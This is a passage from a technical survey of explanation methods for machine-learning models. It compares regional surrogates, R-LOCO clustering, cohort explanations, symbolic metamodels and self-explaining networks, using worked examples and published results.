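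Such losses have a limit. At each step, the best possible set of k surrogates would make up the whole of the current shortfall, so at least one of its members must make up 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well, and the shortfall shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − 1/k each time. After k steps,

C(greedy) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] · C(best) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · C(best).

The last factor is about 0.63. For two surrogates the first factor is 0.75, which guarantees at least six of the seven records in the example.

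The greedy set is guaranteed to cover at least about 63 per cent as many records as the best set of the same size, chosen from the same candidates and scored on the same records. If the best five surrogates cover half the records, the greedy five may therefore cover only about a third. In practice the algorithm came much closer to the best set. On four datasets, with 100 LIME surrogates to choose from, five greedy choices covered 78 to 86 per cent of the records, and the best possible five covered 80 to 87 per cent.

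Seppäläinen and colleagues also offer one version that minimises the average loss and another that balances loss against coverage. Both have the same kind of guarantee, but on the reduction in loss for the first and on the combined score for the second.

They tested the procedure on twelve datasets, with black boxes that included random forests, neural networks and boosted trees. They held back some records, gave each of these the surrogate assigned to its nearest training record, and compared its output with that of f. On most datasets, about five surrogates approximated f at least as well as the full set of several hundred, and adding more brought little improvement. The smaller set can do better because a surrogate fitted around one record may follow details that don't recur nearby, while the selection favours surrogates that suit many records.

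These experiments are the best evidence that refitting for every input is often unnecessary. Using regional surrogates can take far fewer queries, because the candidates don't have to include a surrogate for every record. A random sample of 500 was usually enough. For 100,000 records, fitting 500 LIME surrogates and querying f once per record takes 2.6 million queries, about half a per cent of the 500 million needed to explain every record separately.

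The selected sets, however, were compared with the full set of surrogates, and five surrogates can match 500 even if all of them are poor. On census data about income, a single linear model for all records had a lower loss on the held-back records than the full set. It covered only about 60 per cent of the training records, fewer than the selected sets did, but the coverage score gives sets an advantage because it uses whichever of their surrogates is closest to f.

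A surrogate can also cover a record but give the wrong slopes for it. In the example, the tangent at 2 covers the records at 1 and 3 but has the wrong slope at both. Seppäläinen and colleagues partly check for this with a measure called instability, which applies each record's surrogate to its five nearest neighbours. Small sets also did about as well as full ones on this measure.

In two cases, the surrogates' coefficients could be compared with known rules or theory. In artificial data made from four linear rules, the four selected surrogates had coefficients close to those of the rules. This data suited the method, because the correct answer was itself four linear models. In simulated particle collisions, where a random forest distinguished jets produced by quarks from jets produced by gluons, four surrogates agreed with physical theory, for instance in associating wider jets with gluons.

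### R-LOCO: grouping inputs by what matters to them

A surrogate that serves a whole region can still mix up different rules if the region is badly drawn. Amoukou and Brunel try to avoid this by grouping inputs according to which features matter to their predictions. Their method, R-LOCO, is a regional version of LOCO (Leave Out COvariates), which measures a feature's importance by how much worse predictions become without it. R-LOCO has four steps:

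1. It trains one model on all the features and, for each feature, another model that leaves that feature out.
2. For each record and each feature j, it calculates Δⱼ, the amount by which accuracy falls when feature j is missing.
3. It clusters records that have similar lists of Δ values.
4. It averages Δⱼ within each cluster and gives these averages to every member as its explanation.

The default clustering method, Affinity Propagation, sets the number of clusters automatically. For numerical predictions, accuracy is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the target.

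In the two-rule model that Amoukou and Brunel used against LIME and Shapley values, f is x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is at most 0 and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. For records with x₆ at most 0, the best prediction without x₁ is x₂, so the squared error is x₁², which averages 1/3 for values spread evenly from −1 to 1. Leaving out x₂ also gives an average error of 1/3, and leaving out x₃, x₄ or x₅ gives no error. Without x₆, the best prediction is halfway between the two rules, and the squared error again averages 1/3. The regional explanation is therefore (1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3), with equal weight on the two active features and the switch, and none on the features of the other rule.

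Amoukou and Brunel prove that for a function made of linear rules in separate boxes, the explanation of a cluster entirely within one box depends only on that box's rule. The proof covers features that don't define the borders. If some of the cluster's records come from other boxes, the error grows with their share. For example, with a tenth of the cluster from the wrong side of the x₆ border, x₃ would get an importance of about 0.03 and x₁ about 0.30, so the ranking would stay the same.

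The experiments tested R-LOCO on this model and two harder ones. One has squares and square roots with a single switch, and the other has products of features with two switches. The table shows how many of the locally active features, excluding the switches, each method ranked at the top.

| Method | Two linear rules | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
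| R-LOCO, clustering by feature values | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LOCO, one explanation for all inputs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

Finding the right regions was harder than explaining them. On the products, R-LOCO found 67 per cent of the active features with its own clusters and 94 per cent with the true regions. With a different clustering method, going from 2 clusters to 20 raised the score on the products only from 57 to 64 per cent. On the two linear rules, 2 clusters already gave 98 per cent. So a few regional explanations can be enough when a model has a few clear regimes, but adding more doesn't make up for poorly chosen regions.

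R-LOCO can fail to separate regimes that differ only in the direction of a feature's effect. Let f equal x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when it is negative, with x₂ spread evenly around zero. Removing either feature then gives Δ = x₂² on both sides, so the lists of Δ values are the same and the clustering can't separate the two sides. The resulting explanation shows that both features matter, but not that the effect of x₂ reverses. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed change in the prediction to each list, but this doesn't solve their example, because a record with x₁ negative and x₂ = −0.5 has the same extended list as one with x₁ positive and x₂ = 0.5.

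R-LOCO and other methods were compared on real data about diabetes and Californian house prices by setting each method's highest-ranked features to zero and measuring how much the predictions worsened. On the diabetes data, predictions worsened most when R-LOCO chose the features. The same was true of the top three features on the housing data, but beyond those another regional method, FDT, was slightly ahead. This test favours R-LOCO because R-LOCO also ranks features by how much accuracy is lost when they are missing.

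R-LOCO needs only a table of inputs and predictions, which suits an auditor who can't query f. But an importance of 1/3 doesn't show the direction of the effect, so an applicant can learn that income mattered but not whether a higher income would have helped. The time savings also depend on how many explanations people need. On the Californian data, R-LOCO took 33.5 seconds to train and 0.03 seconds to explain the test inputs, while LIME took 34.7 seconds in total. On the smaller diabetes dataset, R-LOCO took almost twice as long as LIME overall.

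### Cohort explanations

Recent work also uses the term *cohort explanation* for one explanation shared by a group of records. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that explaining every record first and then averaging within groups is not enough, because methods such as LIME may sample far outside the group. If two models agree on every member of a cohort, the cohort should get the same explanation from both, however much the models differ elsewhere. CohEx therefore calculates each record's feature importances using only data from its current cohort, regroups the records, and repeats until the grouping stops improving. In one example, a model predicts a disease from age and family history. Both features matter for young patients with a strong family history, only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with a weak one, and neither matters much for older patients. These three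 statements are easier to read than one explanation per patient, but CohEx doesn't save computation, since it explains every record again in each round. The user also has to set the expected number of cohorts.

### Which region a new input belongs to

These methods still need a rule for choosing an explanation for each new input. With GLEAMS this is simple, because every input falls in one box. CohEx uses the nearest cohort centre, and ExplainReduce uses the nearest training record. R-LOCO assigns an input to the cluster with the smallest total distance to its members. Taken literally, that rule favours small clusters, so the intended measure is presumably the average distance.

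Rules based on distance can assign an input to the wrong region even when the regions are right. In the two-rule model, only the sign of x₆ determines the region, but the distance counts all six features equally. With 1,000 training records spread evenly, a new input's nearest neighbour is on the opposite side of x₆ = 0 about 8 per cent of the time, and the input would then get an explanation with the wrong active features. More irrelevant features would make this error more common. A change of units could too, since measuring income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds can change which applicant is nearest. Seppäläinen and colleagues advise users to choose a distance that suits their data.

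A readable rule for cluster membership would be safer. Amoukou and Brunel trained a small decision tree to predict R-LOCO's clusters in the two-rule model, and the tree's first split was at x₆ = 0. A user can check which side of that split an input is on and see which change would move it to the other side.

Replacing many surrogates with a few also makes the false jumps at borders larger. If x² on [0, 4] is split into five equal pieces, the slope jumps by 1.6 at each border, compared with 4 for two equal pieces. ExplainReduce ignores where the records are, so records that share a surrogate may be scattered among records with different ones. A small change to an input can then switch the explanation more than once.

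### What a few regions leave out

Methods that favour the largest groups can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a lender's model treats 200 of 100,000 applicants by a different rule. Surrogates that cover none of these 200 can still cover 99.8 per cent of applicants. If ExplainReduce starts from 500 randomly chosen records, there is a 37 per cent chance that none comes from this group, in which case the group produces no candidate surrogate. GLEAMS has a similar problem with small regions. With 32,768 points, a region that fills a ten-thousandth of the input space gets about three, too few to justify a cut.

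High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a model has no unusual rules, and those may matter most to a developer looking for faults. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest treating an input that no selected surrogate fits as a possible outlier, and a developer could fit new surrogates for those inputs alone. At the coverage they measured with five LIME surrogates, those inputs would be roughly 14 to 22 per cent of the records. This would miss any record that a surrogate fits by accident.

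Nearly all of this evidence comes from tabular data, where a feature such as income means the same thing in every record. GLEAMS also requires every feature to be continuous. ExplainReduce can in principle handle other data, but only if a surrogate can make predictions for inputs it was not fitted to. LIME's surrogates for images usually can't, because their features are patches of one particular image and have no counterparts in other images.

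## Experiments that replace local explanations with one formula

Neither a linear surrogate nor a finite polynomial describes the survival model f(x) = exp(b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d) globally. Regional explanations don't solve this either, because most still give each feature one slope or score per region. Crabbe and colleagues, who devised this thought experiment, propose allowing functions such as the exponential in the explanation itself.

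Suppose f(x) = exp(x₁ + 0.5x₂). A method that can fit an exponential of a weighted sum needs only one term to describe f everywhere. The user can differentiate that formula to get the slopes at any input, or evaluate it at two inputs to get the exact change between them. The second objection would no longer apply to any black box that had a formula like this.

### From 55 terms to a few

Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that functions of one variable are enough in principle. Any continuous function of d features can take the form

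f(x) = Σ gᵢ( Σ gᵢⱼ(xⱼ) ),

where the outer sum has 2d + 1 terms and the inner sum runs over the features. For ten features, that makes 21 outer functions and 210 inner ones. The theorem guarantees only that these functions are continuous, so they may be too irregular for anyone to read.

Alaa and van der Schaar based *symbolic metamodels* on this theorem in 2019. The method draws its one-variable functions from a family called *Meijer G-functions* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020, *Interpretability and Explainability*). An integral in the complex plane defines each function, and the function's shape depends on four whole numbers and a list of real parameters. Particular settings give x, exp(−x), log(1 + x), the trigonometric functions and most other familiar functions. Because the real parameters can vary smoothly, the algorithm can improve them by gradient descent, a series of small steps that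 each reduce the error. Older methods of *symbolic regression*, which also fit formulas to data, had to search through combinations of building blocks such as "plus" and "sine".

The working version of the 2019 method is much simpler than the theorem. It fits one function to each feature and one to the product of each pair of features, which makes 55 terms for ten features. Even exp(x₁ + x₂) doesn't have this form, so the method can't fully solve the thought experiment.

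Crabbe and colleagues' own method, Symbolic Pursuit, instead applies each function to a weighted sum of all the features:

f̂(x) = w₁g₁(v₁·x) + … + w_K g_K(v_K·x).

Here f̂ is the formula that imitates f, each v is a list of feature weights, and v·x is the weighted sum. The algorithm builds the formula one term at a time:

1. It finds the weights v₁ and the function g₁ that together come closest to f.
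2. It subtracts this term from f and fits the next term to what remains.
3. After each addition, it readjusts the earlier terms.
4. It stops when the remaining error is small enough.

For each new term, the algorithm tries five settings of the four whole numbers and keeps the best. Trying every combination of settings for all 55 terms of a 2019 metamodel would take 5⁵⁵ (about 3 × 10³⁸) fits. Some functions that need a huge number of linear pieces, such as the sum of ten squares, have short formulas of this kind.

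### Fifty formulas

Crabbe and colleagues tested Symbolic Pursuit on five public datasets. They trained a neural network and a support vector machine (SVM), another standard type of model, on 80 per cent of each dataset and tested on the rest. They did this for five random splits of each dataset, which gave 50 formulas. R² is the share of variation that a model reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average.

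| Dataset | Black box | R² of black box on real outcomes | R² of formula against black box | Terms in the five formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Neural network | 0.179 | 0.964 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 |
| Yacht | Neural network | 0.426 | 0.978 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 |
| Boston housing | Neural network | 0.681 | 0.952 | 1, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Energy | Neural network | 0.926 | 0.988 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 |
| Concrete | Neural network | 0.538 | 0.988 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 |
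| Wine | SVM | 0.331 | 0.904 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| Yacht | SVM | 0.555 | 0.973 | 3, 1, 2, 2, 2 |
| Boston housing | SVM | 0.740 | 0.984 | 3, 3, 2, 1, 2 |
| Energy | SVM | 0.928 | 0.985 | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| Concrete | SVM | 0.676 | 0.971 | 3, 5, 3, 1, 5 |

Of the 50 formulas, 15 had one term, 36 had at most two, and 48 had at most three. In a one-term formula, each feature's slope is its weight multiplied by a factor that all the features share, so the ranking of the features is the same at every input where the slopes aren't zero. If the formula's slopes are accurate, users don't need a new ranking for each region.

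The high fidelity is less impressive for the weaker black boxes. A network that accounts for 18 per cent of the variation in wine quality may have learned a very simple function, which any method could imitate. The results don't show how well a single linear model would have matched these black boxes, so it is unclear how much the curves contributed. The energy results are more convincing, because those black boxes predicted real outcomes well.

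In another test, Crabbe and colleagues used a linear function of three features as the model f and compared each method's importance scores with the true weights. The average squared error was 0.02 for Symbolic Pursuit and 0.66 for both LIME and SHAP. The gap is partly due to different definitions of importance, because neither SHAP nor LIME with its default bins is designed to return a linear model's weights.

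### Local explanations without refitting

A user who has the formula can get a local explanation at any input from its Taylor expansion, without new samples or further queries to f.

Crabbe and colleagues demonstrated this on one wine, using a network whose formula had two terms. Alcohol, sulphates and pH were the most important features according to the formula's slopes. LIME selected the same three but also gave importance to free and total sulphur dioxide, which the formula did not. The comparison doesn't show which explanation was right, but they could have settled that by changing the wine's sulphur dioxide values and querying the network.

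The second-order expansion contains the square of each term's weighted sum. Squaring the sum multiplies its features together in pairs, so the 11 weights in one term and a single coefficient describe all 55 pairwise interactions. The coefficient was 0.0623 for the first term and −0.0002 for the second, so almost all the interactions came from the first term. An acidity measure interacted with density, sulphates and alcohol, but not with pH.

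In this compact description, if acidity interacts with both density and alcohol through the same term, then density and alcohol must also interact with each other, whether or not they do in f. One could check any pair that matters with the interaction score based on four queries to f.

The slopes are also calculated from the formula, which can match f's outputs closely while getting f's slopes wrong. For example, between 0 and 1, the line y = x fits the function x + 0.05 sin(40x) with an R² of 0.985, even though the function's slope ranges from −1 to 3.

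### Formulas made of familiar functions

Meijer G-functions include the familiar functions, but gradient descent almost never finds one of them exactly. Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023), in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, therefore use only functions that people recognise, namely cubic polynomials, exponentials, sines, logarithms and a simple ratio.

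The method arranges these functions in a tree. It applies a function to each feature, adds the results in groups, applies another function to each group's sum and adds those results. The algorithm starts with 20 random trees and tunes their parameters by gradient descent. It then keeps the best few and makes new trees from them by swapping branches, changing a function's type or deleting a connection. It can also penalise trees with many connections, which favours shorter formulas.

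Abroshan and colleagues compared the methods on functions with known formulas. The table gives R² for some of them.

| Function | 2019 metamodel | Symbolic Pursuit | Primitive functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−3x₁ + x₂) | 0.273 | 0.958 | 0.996 |
| sin(x₁x₂) | −2.039 | 0.978 | 0.962 |
| exp(−2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ − 3x₄) | not reported | 0.649 | 0.979 |
| sin(x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄) | not reported | −0.097 | 0.950 |
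| x₁x₂ / (x₁² + x₂ + x₃² + 2x₄ + x₅³ + x₆) | not reported | 0.811 | 0.723 |

Symbolic Pursuit did poorly on the four-feature exponential, even though this is almost exactly the thought experiment that motivated the method. The R² of 0.649 depended on a favourable random seed. With the default seed, R² was −0.008, slightly worse than always predicting the average. Rivals ran this test, but it still shows that an algorithm can fail to find a formula that its family of functions includes.

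One likely cause is that Symbolic Pursuit scales each weighted sum and replaces negative values with zero, because Meijer G-functions can be undefined at 0 and 1. If a term's weights have different signs, this makes the term constant over part of the input space. For exp(−3x₁ + x₂), with both features between 0 and 1, a term with weights in the ratio 3 to −1 can match the function exactly on five sixths of the square but is constant on the rest. A second term with the opposite weights could cover the remaining sixth, but the algorithm's formula had only one term. The slope can also jump where the constant part begins, so a continuous formula can still have a false border, as a piecewise description does.

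Abroshan and colleagues also claim that Symbolic Pursuit cannot represent x₁x₂. This seems to be wrong, since

x₁x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½x₁² − ½x₂²,

which is three terms of the permitted kind. But they have a point about readability, because few readers would recognise an interaction in those three squares.

The two methods performed about equally well on real data. On the yacht data, the primitive functions matched the neural network slightly more closely than Symbolic Pursuit did (R² of 0.993 against 0.978) but matched the SVM slightly less closely (0.967 against 0.974). On the energy data, Symbolic Pursuit matched both black boxes more closely.

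Finding the formula for the yacht network took 45 minutes with primitive functions. Symbolic Pursuit took 215 minutes because evaluating one Meijer G-function takes between one and four seconds. At three seconds per record, LIME could explain all 308 records in the yacht dataset in about 15 minutes, so a formula saves computing time only if people want explanations for many more inputs.

On the yacht data, the formula made of primitive functions also predicted real outcomes better than the SVM it approximated, with an R² of 0.829 against 0.781. This is a reason to consider using the formula in place of the SVM. But the formula is wrong as an explanation of the SVM wherever it improves on the SVM's predictions.

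### A readable formula with the wrong slopes

For exp(−3x₁ + x₂), the method of Abroshan and colleagues returned

0.854 · exp( −2.438 sin(1.371x₁ − 0.0318) + 0.684x₂ / (0.016x₂² + 0.204x₂ + 0.426) ).

They count this as a success because the outer function is an exponential, and the average R² for this function was 0.996. But the sine and the ratio do not appear in f, and only approximate −3x₁ and x₂ over the range on which the algorithm fitted them.

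The formula approximates f poorly in one corner of that range. Where both features equal 1, the formula gives 0.23 and f gives 0.14, and the slope with respect to x₁ is −0.18 in the formula and −0.41 in f. Just outside the range, once x₁ passes about 1.17, the sine reverses direction and the formula's output wrongly increases with x₁. The errors in the corner barely affect R² because f's outputs there are small compared with their variation elsewhere.

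Local errors can be larger still. A formula with an R² of 0.98 can match f perfectly on 99 per cent of inputs and be off by 1.4 standard deviations on the remaining 1 per cent. A user who relies on the formula for one decision should therefore compare it with f at that input and at the changed input they are considering.

Symbolic Pursuit's formula for the same exponential is shorter but harder to read. It is a single Meijer G-function with five parameters, including 0.24 and −0.47, and has no familiar equivalent. Crabbe and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas often contain unfamiliar functions, and suggest using Taylor expansions to interpret them. This again gives first-order or second-order explanations at chosen inputs, although they all come from the same formula and need no refitting. Plotting each term would keep more of the information. Each term depends on one weighted sum,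 so a list of weights and a curve describe it completely, even if the function is unfamiliar.

Formula length is thus a poor measure of readability, though Aldeia and de França (2024) note in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* that researchers usually use it as one. They describe one type of formula that makes interactions easier to see because it builds each term from a product of features, so x₁x₂ is a single term. Neither Crabbe and colleagues nor Abroshan and colleagues tested whether people could use a formula to predict f's output.

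### When no short formula exists

Aldeia and de França tested explanation methods on data generated from 100 physics equations. The derivatives of the fitted models, which they call partial effects, were among the most robust explanations. Physics equations suit this approach because a short formula is known to exist, which may not be true for a model of loan defaults.

A continuous formula cannot exactly match some black boxes. Crabbe and colleagues warn that their method may not suit decision trees and random forests, whose outputs jump. In the two-rule model that Amoukou and Brunel used, for example, the output can jump when x₆ crosses zero. Two regional explanations can describe that model, but a continuous formula has to smooth out the jump.

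The number of features is another limit. The 50 formulas come from five datasets with 6 to 13 features each, and Abroshan and colleagues say that symbolic methods are unsuitable for data such as images. The evidence that a few terms are enough comes from tables with few features and two kinds of black box.

### Models whose coefficients change with the input

Another approach is to build a model that supplies its own coefficients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, use the form

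f(x) = θ(x)·h(x),

where h(x) is a short list of understandable features, or simply the input itself, and θ(x) is a list of coefficients that a neural network computes for each input. The coefficients can't be unfaithful in the way a surrogate's can, because the model uses them to make the prediction.

The coefficients θ(x) need not be slopes, though. With h(x) = x, a model can represent x² by setting θ(x) = x. The coefficient at x = 1 is then 1, while the slope is 2. To prevent this, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a training penalty for any difference between the coefficients and the gradient. If the model also has an offset that depends on the input, it can represent x² without a penalty by using the coefficient 2x and the offset −x², because 2x · x − x² = x². At x = 1, the coefficient is then 2 and the offset is −1, which gives the tangent 2x − 1.

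The penalty lowered accuracy only slightly on handwritten digits, from 99.1 per cent without it to 98.7 per cent at its strongest setting. The model's explanations also changed less between neighbouring inputs than those of LIME and SHAP. But LIME and SHAP used only 100 samples per explanation in this test, compared with the 5,000 mentioned earlier for LIME, so sampling noise probably accounts for some of the difference.

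Self-explaining networks avoid refitting, since each prediction comes with its coefficients, but the second objection still applies. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe the model as simple locally but not globally. The user still gets one linear description per input, and the function that connects these descriptions is a neural network that nobody can read.

The network in *HyConEx* (Marszalek, Movsum-zada and colleagues, 2025) produces a linear classifier for each input, together with a changed version of the input that should fall in another class. A refused loan applicant would get the weights behind the refusal and an example of an application that the model would accept. The network learns to make the changed input fall in the intended class, stay close to the original and resemble real members of that class.

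One of their tests shows that weights can classify an input correctly without indicating how far it must move to change the decision. On credit data, they trained a version of the model for accuracy only and shifted each input by the relevant row of weights. None of these shifts produced the intended class, compared with 99.7 per cent after full training.

The full version of HyConEx produced all the changed inputs for the credit data in 0.019 seconds, while CEGP, which searched for each one separately, took almost 12 hours. However, HyConEx's changes were about 15 times as large as CEGP's. A larger change may make the input look more like a real application, and HyConEx's changes were more realistic by the paper's measure, but the applicant would have to change more.

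These models have to replace f, so they can't explain a model that a bank already uses. If the bank trained one to imitate its existing model, it would have another surrogate whose fidelity needed checking. Replacing f can also reduce accuracy. Across 18 datasets, HyConEx had a lower AUC than CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, on 12 and a higher AUC on four, though Marszalek and colleagues describe its accuracy as competitive. It also did worse on 13 of the datasets than IMN, an earlier network that produces a linear classifier for each input but doesn't suggest changes.

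On 10 of the 18 datasets, plain logistic regression, which uses one formula that is linear in log-odds, was at least as accurate as HyConEx, a network that gives every input its own coefficients.
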